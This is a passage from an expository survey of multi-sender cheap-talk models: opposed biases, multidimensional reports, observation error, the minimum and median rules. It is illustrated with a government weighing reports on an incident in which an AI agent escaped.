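The dividing line must be no higher than 1 − 2u for objections to work and no lower than 2d for rebuttals to work. Such a line exists only if the biases add up to one half or less, so this arrangement works for the same pairs of biases as simultaneous reporting. Its advantage is that after a disagreement, the government sides with one of the senders instead of having to choose a response that neither asked for.

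Rebuttal restrains exaggeration only if the party replying wants a lower figure, so it would not work between the service and the security vendor, who both want a stronger response.

### When the government falls back on what it already believed

The literature on opposed observers began with legislatures, which take advice from committees that want different policies. In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules with a Heterogeneous Committee*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1989) modeled two experts with opposed biases who report simultaneously to a legislature. According to Battaglini, they drew their conclusions from an equilibrium that isn't fully revealing, without proving that full revelation was impossible. The one-half condition shows that full revelation is often possible.

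It may still be reasonable to expect less than full revelation. Suppose the government treats mismatched reports as uninformative and responds at 0.5. With biases of 0.1 each, both senders will report honestly if the severity is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. At a severity of 0.25, the service wants a response of 0.35. If its report differs from the other sender's, the response is 0.5, which is further from 0.35 than 0.25 is. At 0.31, it wants 0.41, and 0.5 is slightly closer to that than 0.31 is, so it prefers to disagree. Between 0.3 and 0.7, one sender or the other would often rather disagree, so both report only that the incident is of middling severity, and the government responds at 0.5.

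The expected loss is 0.4³/12, or about 0.005. That is a sixth of the loss with either sender alone but eight times the loss when the developer reports first and the service may object. If the biases were 1/4 each, the middle range would cover the whole scale and the reports would be useless.

| Procedure | What the government learns exactly, biases of 0.1 | Expected loss | What it learns exactly, biases of 1/4 | Expected loss |
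|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sender alone | nothing, but it can tell two ranges apart | 0.0308 | nothing | 0.0833 |
| Both at once, with a response of 0.5 to any mismatch | below 0.3 and above 0.7 | 0.0053 | nothing | 0.0833 |
| Developer first, then the service may object | below 0.8 | 0.0007 | below 0.5 | 0.0104 |
| Developer, service, then the developer's rebuttal | every severity | 0 | every severity | 0 |
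| Both at once, with deterrent responses | every severity | 0 | every severity | 0 |

Falling back on 0.5 is more plausible than responding at 0.35 to reports of 0.50 and 0.55, especially if the reports are far apart. But it is hard to defend when they are close, because a government that heard 0.25 from one source and 0.26 from the other would have to disregard both and respond at 0.5.

Gilligan and Krehbiel asked whether a legislature should limit its own choices. Under an open rule, the legislature can adopt any policy after hearing the experts, much as the government in the cheap-talk model can choose any response. Under a closed rule, it must choose between a committee's proposal and the status quo. Krishna and Morgan report that Gilligan and Krehbiel found no difference in outcomes between the two rules when the experts had opposed biases.

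Krishna and Morgan later disagreed, finding in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001) that a legislature advised by a divided committee can achieve full efficiency under the open rule but never under the closed rule. This supports keeping every response available, because a legislature that can choose only between a proposal and the status quo may lack the one response that would have kept its advisers honest. But when the experts report simultaneously on a single scale, they reveal everything they know under the open rule only if they expect the legislature to respond in extreme ways to small disagreements. Without that expectation, the legislature can't count on the gain.

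## Warnings that cover more than one question

So far the government has asked its observers a single question, but real warnings often cover several, such as how severe an incident was and how far a foreign country was responsible for it. An observer who is biased on both questions may still have no reason to distort some combination of the two answers. Battaglini showed that if two observers are biased in different directions, the government can learn both answers exactly, without threatening anyone with an extreme response.

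### Adding and subtracting the reports

Suppose someone in the rival country may have tampered with the AI agent before it escaped. The government wants to know the severity of the incident, s, and the rival country's responsibility for it, f, which also runs from 0 to 1. It now responds with measures against the agent, which should match s, and measures against the rival country, which should match f. Its loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

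Sender 1, the security vendor, also sells protection against foreign attacks, so it wants stronger measures on both questions. If the truth is (0.6, 0.2) and its bias is 0.1 on each question, it wants a response of (0.7, 0.3), so its bias points along (1, 1). Sender 2, the rival's intelligence service, wants the agent shut down and its own country spared. For the same truth, it wants (0.7, 0.1), so its bias points along (1, −1).

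The government can't trust either sender on severity (s) alone or on responsibility (f) alone. The vendor wants both figures raised by the same amount, which wouldn't change s − f, so the government believes the vendor only about the difference. The service wants one figure raised and the other lowered by the same amount, which wouldn't change s + f, so the government believes the service only about the sum. The vendor reports a difference of 0.4, and the service reports a sum of 0.8. Adding the two reports gives 2s = 1.2, so s = 0.6. Subtracting the vendor's report from the service's gives 2f = 0.4, so f = 0.2.

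The senders can file ordinary warnings that include both figures. The difference is still 0.4 if the vendor reports its own target, (0.7, 0.3), and the sum is still 0.8 if the service reports (0.7, 0.1).

To see why the vendor doesn't lie about the difference, suppose it reports 0.6 instead of 0.4. With the sum still at 0.8, the government responds at (0.7, 0.1). The vendor gets the measures it wanted against the agent, but the measures against the rival fall to 0.1 when it wanted 0.3. Its loss rises from 0.02 to 0.04. In general, if the vendor's bias is b on each question and it overstates the difference by e, its loss is

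(e/2 − b)² + (−e/2 − b)² = 2b² + e²/2.

The vendor incurs the first term even if it is honest. The second term is the penalty for lying, and b does not appear in it, so a vendor with a bias of 10 would lose just as much by lying as one with a bias of 0.1. The same formula holds for the service when it misstates the sum.

On a single scale, a sender with a bias of 1/2 was already an extremist. Battaglini concluded in 2002 that with two or more questions, full revelation is generally possible however large the conflict of interest. He thought this might explain a puzzle about the US Congress, where some committees hold much stronger views than the chamber they advise. Single-scale models imply that such committees would convey little, but when there are several questions, they can still be informative if another adviser is biased in a different direction.

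### Directions that work and directions that fail

The biases do not have to be at right angles. Suppose sender 2 is a hospital network that the agent damaged, instead of the service. It wants stronger measures against the agent and does not care who gets the blame, so its bias points along (1, 0). In the general construction, each sender reports the combination along which the other's bias points. So the hospital network reports s + f and the vendor reports s.

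Asking the vendor about severity works, even though the vendor would like to exaggerate it, because the hospital network has fixed the sum of severity and responsibility at 0.8. Every 0.1 the vendor adds to severity takes 0.1 off responsibility, and the vendor wants both to be higher. The hospital network can change only the responsibility figure, which it has no wish to distort.

The method fails when both biases point along one line. The developer in the opening case wants weaker measures against its agent and stronger ones against the rival country, because a foreign saboteur would excuse the failure of its own safeguards. Its bias points along (−1, 1), opposite to the service's. Both will report the sum honestly but not the difference, so the government learns twice that s + f = 0.8, and the truth could still be (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6) or any other pair with that sum. To find the difference,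 the government must again rely on two observers with opposed biases on a single scale.

Battaglini's proof works even if the two directions differ only slightly, but the answer is then very sensitive to error. If the biases point along (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), the government hears that s + f is 0.80 and that s + 0.9f is 0.78. It multiplies the gap of 0.02 by ten to find f, so an error of 0.01 in either report changes its estimate of f by 0.1.

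### Agreements between the senders, and the order of reports

In the worked example, both senders would prefer a response of (0.7, 0.2) to the correct one, because both want stronger measures against the agent. They could get it by agreeing that the vendor will report a difference of 0.5 and the service a sum of 0.9. But if the service keeps its word, the vendor does better by reporting the true difference of 0.4, which produces a response of (0.65, 0.25) and leaves the service worse off than if both had been honest. Battaglini proves that with squared losses no such agreement can hold, whereas two senders with similar biases could easily agree to defeat the lower-report rule.

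The example also works if one sender hears the other's report before giving its own, because the vendor does best to report the true difference, and the service the true sum, whatever the other has reported. This depends on their biases being at right angles. With the hospital network as sender 2, a vendor that goes first can report a severity of 0.7. The hospital network then raises its sum to 0.9 to keep the responsibility at 0.2, and the vendor gets a response of (0.7, 0.2).

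If s and f have no upper or lower limits, any reported difference and any reported sum are together consistent with some possible incident. The government therefore never faces incompatible reports and does not need the implausible beliefs that supported full revelation on a single scale. The equilibrium also still holds if there is a small chance that one sender is mistaken about the facts, provided that everyone knows the directions of the biases.

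### News that leaks from one question to the other

Levy and Razin (2007) point out in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that an answer to one question often reveals something about another, which limits what a sender can communicate. Their working paper *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* analyses this problem for a government with a single sender.

Suppose the vendor is the only source and every combination of s and f is equally likely. If it reports that s − f is 0.4, the possible incidents run from (0.4, 0) to (1, 0.6), and the government responds at the midpoint, (0.7, 0.3). The two parts of the response always add up to 1, so the vendor can't raise the total and reports honestly however biased it is. The government's expected loss is 1/12, half of what it would be without a report.

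Now suppose that incidents in which severity far exceeds foreign responsibility also tend to be more severe overall. If the vendor reports a difference of 0.4 between the two, the government might respond with (0.7, 0.3), where severity comes first. If it reports 0, the government might respond with (0.3, 0.3). When the truth is (0.3, 0.3) and the vendor's bias is more than 0.2 on each question, the vendor prefers to report 0.4. It wants the same difference as the government does, but it overstates that difference so that the government will infer greater severity.

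Levy and Razin prove that a single sender with a large enough bias can convey information only under conditions that a small change would break, such as the perfectly even odds in the first example. Even at those odds, a very biased vendor that cared more about one question than the other could convey nothing. With moderate biases, asking both questions can still help. In one of their examples, a sender too biased to be informative on either question alone can credibly say which of the two figures is relatively high.

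This result is consistent with Battaglini's, because a second sender can keep a report about one quantity from changing the government's beliefs about another. Once the service has reported a sum of 0.8 and the government knows the figure is exact, nothing the vendor says about the difference can change the government's estimate of the sum. Levy and Razin acknowledge this, and note that it depends on both senders having exactly the same information. They conjecture, but don't prove, that their result extends to several imperfectly informed senders.

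A small calculation supports their concern. Suppose the government has some doubt about the service's sum, so it raises both parts of its response by 0.005 for each 0.1 the vendor adds to the difference. If the government otherwise takes the reports at face value, a vendor with a bias of 0.1 on each question will overstate the difference by about 0.02. A vendor with a bias of 1 will overstate it by about 0.2, so even this small effect on the government's response makes the size of the bias matter again.

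### Limits on the response

When the scales run from 0 to 1, some pairs of reports describe an impossible incident. If the service reports a sum of 0.8 and the vendor a difference of 0.9, the implied responsibility is −0.05. Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favours education and the other the military, and their reports may together call for more than the budget. As on a single scale, the response to such a pair determines whether lying is advantageous.

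Choosing the nearest possible response doesn't always deter false reports. Suppose an incident has a severity of 0.6 and the rival country had no responsibility for it. The service correctly reports the sum of severity and responsibility as 0.6, but the vendor, with a bias of 0.1 on each question, reports the difference as 0.7. The reports imply a severity of 0.65 and a responsibility of −0.05. The measures against the rival can't fall below zero, so the nearest possible response is (0.65, 0), and the vendor loses nothing by exaggerating. The government can prevent this by setting responsibility at 0 and severity at the service's sum, 0.6. The vendor then gains nothing by exaggerating, and the service gains nothing by understating the sum.

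Other impossible pairs have no such remedy. Suppose both biases are so large that each sender cares only about how far the response goes in its own direction. To deter the vendor, the sum of the response's two parts can't exceed the sum the service reports. To deter the service, the first part minus the second can't exceed the difference the vendor reports. Adding these conditions shows that the first part can't exceed the severity the two reports imply. If that severity is negative, no possible response deters both senders.

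For example, suppose the incident did no harm, the service reports a sum of 0.4, and the vendor reports a difference of −0.5. Either the responsibility is 0.4 and the vendor is exaggerating it, or the responsibility is 0.5 and the service is understating it. Any response near these figures rewards either the vendor or the service.

When the biases are smaller, the government can deter both senders from lying by choosing a response far enough from their targets. If each sender has a bias of size b on each question, the responses that would tempt it to lie form a disc of radius b√2 around its target. By Ambrus and Takahashi's test, full revelation fails if two such discs can cover the whole square of possible responses, which happens when the radius exceeds √5/4, or b exceeds about 0.395. They also show that if one sender's bias exceeds 1/2 on both questions and the other is biased in the opposite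 direction on either one, full revelation is impossible however small the second sender's bias is.

Even when a deterrent exists, a small discrepancy between reports can require a large response. Suppose both biases are 0.1 on each question, and the service reports (0, 0) while the vendor reports (0, 0.05). If the service is honest, the vendor would welcome a small increase in either part of the response. If the vendor is honest, the service would welcome a response of (0, 0). The mildest response that deters both is (0, 0.2), and it stays the same however close the reports are. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that for biases in directions like these, no fully revealing equilibrium is robust, whatever the size of the biases.

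Small biases may still do little practical damage. Suppose the government takes the reports at face value unless they imply a negative severity, in which case it sets the severity at 0 and the responsibility at the service's sum. A service with a bias of 0.1 on each question would gain by understating the sum only if the severity was below about 0.04. A service with a very large bias would gain by understating it whenever the responsibility exceeded the severity.

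### A response that both senders like least

Ambrus and Takahashi find that if the senders' biases can be any size, full revelation is possible only if one available response is the worst for both senders. The government can then choose that response whenever the reports are incompatible, so neither sender will want to cause a mismatch. A very biased sender likes least the response that goes furthest against its bias. This is (0, 0) for the vendor and (0, 1) for the service, which leaves the agent alone and punishes the service's own country as severely as possible.

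| What two very biased senders want | Response that both like least | Full revelation |
|---|---|---|
| Both want stronger measures against the agent and the rival | (0, 0) | possible |
| One wants stronger measures against the agent only, the other against the rival only | (0, 0) | possible |
| Both want stronger measures against the agent, but they disagree about the rival | none | impossible |
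| They disagree about both | none | impossible |

When the government can set each part of the response freely between 0 and 1, the condition is met as long as the senders aren't biased in opposite directions on either question. In the budget example, the worst outcome for both advisers is all the money going to healthcare, so the policymaker can learn everything from them. If the possible responses formed a disc instead of a square, only senders biased in the same direction would have a common worst response.

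The government doesn't have to use this worst response for every small discrepancy. Meyer and colleagues show how to replace it with a milder one close to what the senders reported. If both senders want more on both questions, the government can act on the lower severity figure and the lower responsibility figure, which extends the lower-report rule to two questions.

If very biased senders have no common worst response, further rounds of discussion don't make full revelation possible. But Ambrus and Takahashi show that unless the biases point in exactly opposite directions, a robust equilibrium exists in which the government does better than with no reports, however large the biases are. The vendor and the service both want stronger measures against the agent, and the government can use that shared leaning much as it does under the lower-report rule.

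### Pairing questions in a real warning

Battaglini begins with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter rules presented evidence about health and the environment, while opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. If each side were biased only on its favourite subject, his method would rely on environmentalists for the effect on jobs and on the industry for the effect on health. A government that relies on what each party volunteers may therefore hear mainly about the question on which that party is least trustworthy. To use the method, the government has to ask each party to estimate both effects.

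The government must also be able to act on each question separately. If it can only decide whether to shut the agent down, the vendor loses nothing by exaggerating the severity in its answer to the second question.

The government must also know how each sender weighs the two questions against each other. Suppose the vendor gives errors in the measures against the agent four times as much weight as errors in the measures against the rival. With a bias of 0.1 on each question, the vendor would then report a difference of 0.52 instead of 0.40 and get a response of (0.66, 0.14). The government can correct for this by asking the service for 4s + f instead of s + f, but only if it knows the weights.

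Severity and urgency would probably make a poor pair of questions. A party that wants a stronger response usually wants it sooner too, so most observers' biases would lie close to one line.

A better pair might be the severity of an incident and the developer's share of the fault, now called f, with the rest falling on the cloud provider that hosted its agent. Both firms want a mild response, but each wants the other to take the blame. If each cares equally about the two questions, the developer's bias points along (−1, −1) and the provider's along (−1, 1). The government can then take s − f from the developer and s + f from the provider. When these firms reported only on severity, the second to speak had no reason to correct the first one's understatement. With fault also at stake and their biases at right angles, the second firm would not go along with a false account. But because the firms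 disagree about fault, the government can't deter reports that together imply a severity above 1 if their biases are large, so the method would then be least reliable for the most severe incidents.

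## Imperfect observation and unknown biases

Most of the results so far depend on the assumptions that both observers saw the incident exactly as it was and that the government knows how each of them is biased. Neither assumption is likely to hold in the opening case.

### When honest observers disagree

Battaglini showed that when two observers have opposed biases on a single scale, even a tiny chance of error undoes honest reporting, because the government can no longer assume that every mismatch between their reports means an observer lied.

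*Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith, 1993) compares a legislature that asks one expert committee for advice with one that asks two, either together or one after the other. Later writers group its model with those in which the experts' errors are large.

In a simple example with large errors, each observer has only an alarm, which goes off with probability equal to the severity of the incident. The two alarms err independently (errors with a common origin are a separate problem). With one honest observer, the average severity is 2/3 if it reports an alarm and 1/3 if it reports none, and the government's expected loss is 1/18, or about 0.056. With two honest observers, the government responds at 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 for zero, one or two alarms, and its expected loss falls to 1/24, or about 0.042.

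Now suppose the service has an upward bias and its alarm stayed silent. If it is the only source, a false alarm raises the response from 1/3 to 2/3. That increase is too large for the service to gain from lying unless its bias is more than 1/6. If a second observer is reporting honestly, a false alarm raises the response by only 1/4, and the service will lie if its bias is more than 1/8. A service with a bias of 0.15 therefore reports honestly when it is the only source but lies when there is a second honest observer. The limit of 1/8 is the same whether the observers are biased in the same direction or in opposite directions, and whether or not one hears the other's report first. This is because every pair of reports can arise honestly, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied and the government has no grounds to punish it.

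Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, found the same trade-off in a more general model. The government reduces error by combining more reports, but each report then becomes less truthful, so full revelation is never possible. He also found that the outcome approaches the ideal as the experts' observations become more precise.

### Splitting the figure between two observers

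*Almost fully revealing cheap talk with imperfectly informed senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2014) showed that reports on a single scale can also come close to full revelation when errors are small and the scale is long compared with the biases. Its method gives each observer a different piece of the answer.

Suppose both biases are 1/40 and the severity is 0.437. The service reports only the second decimal, 3. The developer adds the first two decimals, 4 and 3, and reports the last digit of the sum, 7. The government subtracts 3 from 7 to recover the first decimal, 4. (If the result were negative, it would add ten.) It now knows the severity is between 0.43 and 0.44 and responds at 0.435.

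Either report alone would be almost useless. A second decimal of 3, for example, leaves ten short ranges, one in each tenth of the scale. A false digit also changes the first decimal that the government computes. Suppose the service wants a response of 0.462. If it honestly reports 3, the government responds at 0.435. If it reports 2, the government computes a first decimal of 5 and responds at 0.525, which is further from 0.462. If it reports 4, the response falls to 0.345. Any single lie moves the response by at least 0.09, so honesty is best for any bias up to 0.04 in either direction.

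The government's expected loss is about 0.000008, a thousandth of its loss with the service alone. In general, Ambrus and Lu divide the scale into n blocks of n ranges each. A lie moves the response by roughly 1/n, while each range is only 1/n² wide, so the division can be fine only if the biases are small. On a scale from 0 to 1, no division of this kind works if both biases exceed 1/16, so none works in the opening case, where the biases are 1/9.

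One round of reports is enough when each observer usually sees the exact severity but occasionally sees something unrelated to it, as when an analyst opens the logs of a different incident. Every pair of digits corresponds to some severity, so the government never receives incompatible reports. If each observer is wrong one time in a hundred, the government's best response to the digits 3 and 7 changes only from 0.435 to about 0.436, and each observer still strictly prefers to report honestly.

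The method has a serious weakness, though, because the two reports don't overlap and the government can't check one against the other. If the service has looked at the wrong incident, the government responds to a severity in the wrong tenth of the scale and has no sign of the error. If such errors happen one time in a hundred, the government's expected loss rises from 0.000008 to about 0.003. Ambrus and Lu conclude that consulting two experts is better than handing the decision to one of them if errors are rare enough. In this example, that means fewer than about four errors in a thousand.

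### When every observation is slightly off

The method fails in one round if the observers are always slightly wrong about the severity. Suppose the true figure is 0.440. The service sees 0.441 and reports 4, while the developer sees 0.439 and reports 7. The government computes a first decimal of 3 and responds at 0.345. If the readings are swapped, it responds at 0.535.

The observers would anticipate this. Near 0.44, the service prefers the mistake that leads to 0.535, so it keeps reporting 3 when it sees slightly more than 0.44. The developer prefers the mistake that leads to 0.345, so it keeps reporting 7. Each now has another reason to switch later, because it expects the other to do so, and the boundary keeps moving. Ambrus and Lu (2013) give a similar example in their July 2013 draft and say they do not know how much information one round can convey with errors of this kind.

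A second round solves the problem under stricter conditions. Suppose the developer's reading is always within 0.002 of the service's, and the service sees 0.441. In the first round, the service announces a set of boundaries 0.004 apart, placed so that its own reading falls in the middle of a range. That range runs from 0.439 to 0.443, so it must contain the developer's reading. The announcement leaves about 250 possible ranges, so it reveals little by itself. In the second round, the two observers identify the range by splitting its number between them as before.

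The service could shift the boundaries up by 0.001 to make its reading look like 0.442. But the developer's reading might then fall in the range below, and the mismatch would move the response to another part of the scale. The developer's report serves only to deter the service from misreporting. The government learns the service's reading exactly but nothing more about the developer's, so it can't average the two to reduce the error.

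The July draft also describes an impartial mediator who receives both readings in private. If both senders could be reporting honestly, the mediator passes the readings to the government. Otherwise, the mediator replaces them with an invented pair based on a random severity, drawn from a distribution in which extreme values are common enough to make the senders' expected loss infinite. Any lie risks triggering this response, so nobody lies. The threat works only if the severity scale is unbounded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sender's loss from even the worst response is limited, so a very small exaggeration that is almost never caught can still benefit the sender.

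*Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk*, a March 2013 draft, extends the two-round method to long but limited scales. For small continuous errors, the published article's abstract claims the result only on unlimited scales.

### What survives a wider range of errors

In the digit method, both observers must change their reports at the same severity. At 0.44, for example, the service's report changes from 3 to 4 and the developer's from 7 to 8. *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu, 2018), a preliminary draft, describes Lu's earlier finding that an equilibrium generally can't include such joint changes if it must withstand a broader class of errors. Then only one observer changes its report at each boundary, the number of ranges is finite, and the reports can't come arbitrarily close to revealing the exact severity to the government.

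The draft itself studies equilibria in which a higher report always brings a stronger response. The observer with the upward bias then conveys information only about the lower part of the scale, and the one with the downward bias only about the upper part. With biases of 1/9 each, the government can tell three ranges apart:

| What the service says | What the developer says | Severity | Response |
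|---|---|---|---|
| mild | not grave | below 0.19 | 0.09 |
| not mild | not grave | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.50 |
| not mild | grave | above 0.81 | 0.91 |

The government learns most when an observer reports something the observer would rather not be true. At the lower boundary, the service wants a response of about 0.30, halfway between 0.09 and 0.50, so it is willing to switch there. If the service says "mild" and the developer says "grave", the government can respond at 0.50, and neither gains by contradicting the other.

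The expected loss is about 0.022, compared with 0.033 from either observer alone. With biases of 1/40, the government can tell seven ranges apart, and its loss is about 0.0045 instead of 0.0083. These gains are far smaller than those in the models without observation errors, but they are probably a better guide to what two opposed observers can add when nobody knows exactly how their readings go wrong.

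### Keeping the response close to the reports

Meyer and colleagues deal with observation error by requiring robustness. A fully revealing equilibrium is robust if, for every severity θ and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the response is within ε of θ whenever both observers see a severity within δ of θ. This must hold whatever the observers' biases are. The digit method fails this test because readings of 0.439 and 0.441 can produce a response of 0.345.

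The lower-report rule passes the test, but the test assumes that nobody expects mistakes. Passing shows that an unforeseen error would do limited damage. It doesn't show that the observers would stay honest once they knew that errors were possible, and Krishna and Morgan observed that under this rule they would not.

Meyer and colleagues use this definition to study a government that doesn't know the observers' biases. When reports don't match, the government's response has to deter lying under every bias the observers might have. If an observer with any one of those biases would prefer that response to the result of honest reporting, that observer will lie, and the government can't tell that it faces such an observer.

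The requirement is demanding even on a single scale. Suppose each observer has a bias of up to 0.1 in an unknown direction, and the reports are 0.50 and 0.55. The response must then be 0.30 or less, or 0.75 or more. If the government knew that the lower report came from the developer and the higher one from the service, and that their biases were opposed, 0.35 or 0.70 would be enough. A rule based only on the two figures can deter every lie if neither bias exceeds 1/6. This limit rises to 1/4 when the government knows that the observers have opposed biases of equal size.

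### The minimum rule for two questions

In the earlier example, a government must set measures against the agent based on severity, and measures against the rival country based on that country's responsibility. Each observer wants stronger measures against the agent, the rival country, or both, but the government doesn't know how large each observer's bias is or how it is divided between the two. One observer reports severity and responsibility as (0.6, 0.2), and the other reports (0.5, 0.4).

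The minimum rule takes the lower figure on each question and gives (0.5, 0.2). The government can't choose something closer to the reports, such as (0.5, 0.3), because that could reward a lie. The truth may be (0.6, 0.2), and the second observer may care only about punishing the rival. Its lie would then have raised the measures against the rival from 0.2 to 0.3, which it would welcome if it wanted an increase of more than 0.1. Under the minimum rule, the same lie would have weakened the measures against the agent and gained the observer nothing.

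The government can correct the reports less when it knows more about the observers' biases. Suppose it knows that neither observer wants a larger increase in the measures against the rival than in those against the agent. The possible biases then run from (1, 0), where an observer cares only about the measures against the agent, to (1, 1), where it cares about both equally. The government compares the two reports along each of these two directions and takes the lower value. The lower severity is 0.5, and the lower sum of severity and responsibility is 0.8, so the response is (0.5, 0.3). This is the general form of the minimum rule with two questions. Any bias between the extremes is a mixture of them, so a response that deters misreporting at both extremes also deters it for every bias in between.

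The rule works only if the response it calls for is available. Meyer and colleagues give a geometric test for this, which is easiest to picture as a map. Measures against the agent increase towards the east and measures against the rival towards the north, so that the available responses form a square. Two arrows show the most different directions in which the observers might be biased, and another arrow points straight inwards from each side of the square. Full revelation is impossible if any inward arrow falls strictly between the two bias directions; otherwise, the minimum rule achieves it.

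| Side of the square | Inward arrow | Biases from east to north | Biases from south-east to north-east |
|---|---|---|---|
| West: no measures against the agent | east | on the edge, so allowed | between them, so it fails |
| East: full measures against the agent | west | outside | outside |
| South: no measures against the rival | north | on the edge, so allowed | outside |
| North: full measures against the rival | south | outside | outside |

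Observers whose biases all point anywhere from east to north want stronger measures on one question or both, and together they pass the test. The security vendor leans north-east and the rival's intelligence service leans south-east, and as a pair they fail the test at the western side, as in the earlier example of an incident that did no harm.

Slightly more uncertainty about observers' biases can make cross-checking fail where it would otherwise work. Suppose one observer might be a vendor that wants strong measures against the rival but slightly weaker measures against the agent, because the agent's developer is a customer. The possible biases now extend slightly west of north, and the arrow from the southern side falls between the extremes. If the rival had no responsibility and the reported severities were 0.5 and 0.6, a response that deters every possible bias would require negative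 measures against the rival.

Meyer and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the directions of the biases adds no further obstacle. If full revelation would be possible for every pair of known directions within the range, a single rule works for all of them, apart from some exceptional cases. With three or more questions, checking only the pairs at the extremes of the range isn't enough. All of these results assume that the biases could be any size.

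### Asking the observers about their biases first

The government could instead ask the observers what they want before it asks what they saw. In the Ashoka University discussion paper *Communicating Bias*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) examine when the observers would answer honestly. In their model, all experts are biased in the same direction, but each expert's bias is either high or low, and only that expert knows which. The experts declare their biases before anyone has observed the hazard. The decision-maker then chooses one expert, who observes the exact severity and reports on it.

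With only one expert, the decision-maker cannot get an honest declaration of bias unless it ignores the expert's later report. For example, if the bias is either 1/5 or 1/6, an expert of either type can distinguish two ranges. An expert with the high bias gains about 0.0128 by passing as the less biased type, because the decision-maker then discounts its reports too little. An expert with the low bias loses about 0.0117 by passing as the more biased type. No extra reward for declaring a high bias can keep both types honest, because it would have to be at least 0.0128 for the first and at most 0.0117 for the second.

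More informative communication can't serve as that reward either. If the expert can distinguish n ranges after declaring the low bias l and m ranges after declaring the high bias h, the two types' gains from lying add up to

(h − l)²(2 − 1/n − 1/m).

This is positive unless n and m are both 1, so at least one type always gains by lying.

With two experts, the decision-maker can make its treatment of each depend on what the other declares. If both declare the same bias, it picks one at random and uses that expert's report. If they declare different biases, it picks the one declaring the lower bias but ignores the report and responds at 0.5. When high biases are common, an expert with a high bias is therefore more likely to have its report used if it admits the bias, because its declaration is more likely to match the other's. In the example, both types declare their bias honestly if the chance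 of a high bias is between 0.61 and 0.81, assuming that being passed over is at least as bad for an expert as being chosen and ignored.

Having the experts declare their biases honestly can leave the decision-maker worse off. If the chance of a high bias is 0.7, the experts declare different biases 42 per cent of the time, and the decision-maker then learns nothing about the hazard. Its expected loss is about 0.069, compared with about 0.057 if it skipped the declarations and consulted one expert at random. Being told that expert's bias by someone else would not reduce this loss further. This fits an earlier result by Li and Madarász, summarised by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that a decision-maker may prefer not to have an expert's bias disclosed.

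The paper claims that declarations can help if the decision-maker can commit to choosing between the experts with fixed odds. In its example, the biases are 0.072 and 0.2, the probability of the high bias is between 0.068 and 0.092, and declarations are compared with reports that distinguish two ranges. But under the paper's own condition, reports without declarations are limited to two ranges only if that probability exceeds about 0.118. At 0.08, an equilibrium with three ranges exists and leaves the decision-maker slightly better off than declarations do, so the example doesn't establish the claimed benefit.

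The model also fits the opening case poorly because the developer and the service have already seen the incident. Anything they say about their interests at that point may be meant to influence how the government interprets their reports. A government that wants to use declarations would have to collect them before an incident.

### What a duty officer would have to know

The official on duty when the reports arrive would need different information for each of these methods.

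| Method | About the biases | About errors of observation |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the figure, one round | an upper limit on their size, but not their direction | that large errors are very rare and readings are otherwise exact |
| Splitting the figure, two rounds | an upper limit on their size | how far apart two honest readings can be at each severity |
| One observer changing its report at each boundary | the size and direction of both | that errors are small |
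| Minimum rule | the range of possible directions, but not their size | nothing, as long as the observers don't expect errors |
| Declarations of bias | the two possible sizes, how common each is, and what an expert loses by being passed over | that the chosen expert will see the hazard exactly |

An officer can often infer the direction of a bias from an observer's business or political interests. Its size is much harder to judge, because it depends on how much harm the observer would accept to get the response it wants. This difficulty is a reason to use the minimum rule when all the observers want stronger measures, or all want weaker ones. The officer can't use that rule for the developer and the rival's intelligence service, who disagree about a single figure, and every other method in the table requires knowing something about the size of their biases.

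## Three or more observers, shared sources and coordinated reports

A third observer lets the government learn an incident's severity without knowing anything about the observers' biases. Suppose the developer, the intelligence service and the security vendor all observed the severity exactly. They file sealed reports at the same time, and the government acts on the middle figure.

If the severity is 0.40 and both the service and the vendor report 0.40, the middle figure is 0.40 whatever the developer reports. Likewise, neither the service nor the vendor can change the middle figure when the other two report honestly. Nobody gains by lying alone, so honest reporting is an equilibrium whatever the size or direction of the biases.

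With two observers, the government can't tell which of two mismatched reports is false, so it sometimes has to threaten a response far from what either report called for. With three, it can believe the two that match, so an observer acting alone can do no harm, even one with extreme preferences.

Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz state this result as a majority rule in *Resilient Information Aggregation* (2023). In their model, a mediator collects the senders' reports, accepts the state that most senders name, and recommends one of two actions to the receiver. With three or more fully informed senders, the mediator can achieve any outcome that leaves the receiver at least as well off as it would be acting without information, whatever the senders' interests. On a continuous scale, the median is more practical than a majority, because reports of 0.399, 0.401 and 0.404 have a median but no majority.

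As with the lower-report rule for two like-biased senders, though, a sender gains nothing by reporting honestly, because it does at least as well by reporting its own target. If the target lies between the other two figures, the sender gets exactly what it wants. Otherwise, it gets whichever of those figures is closer to its target, and no other report could bring the result closer.

If all three observers report their targets, the response differs from the true severity by the middle of the three biases. With biases of −1/9, 1/40 and 1/9, a severity of 0.40 leads to a response of 0.425, and the government loses about 0.0006. The government can keep the loss small by choosing a third observer whose bias is small and falls between those of two observers biased in opposite directions. The sizes of the other two biases then don't affect the loss.

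### When two of the three coordinate

Two observers who agree on a false figure outvote an honest third. If the service and the vendor both report 0.425 and the developer reports the true 0.40, the government responds at the middle figure, 0.425. Neither the service nor the vendor has a reason to break the agreement, because 0.425 is exactly what the service wants, and the vendor, which would prefer 0.51, can't raise the middle figure by itself.

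The damage grows with the smaller of the two biases. Two vendors, each with a bias of 0.3, could raise the response to the same incident to 0.70, and the government would lose 0.09. It would lose only 0.01 if it ignored every report and responded at 0.5.

The observers may not even need to meet, because a vendor that sees the service's report before filing its own will match it.

Among any three biased observers, at least two lean the same way, so some pair can usually gain from coordinating. Among five, at least three lean the same way, which is again a majority. Adding biased observers makes an agreement harder to organise but doesn't remove the motive for one. Including a neutral observer helps more, because if one observer wants a stronger response, another wants a weaker response and the third is neutral, no two of them can agree on a false figure that both prefer to the truth.

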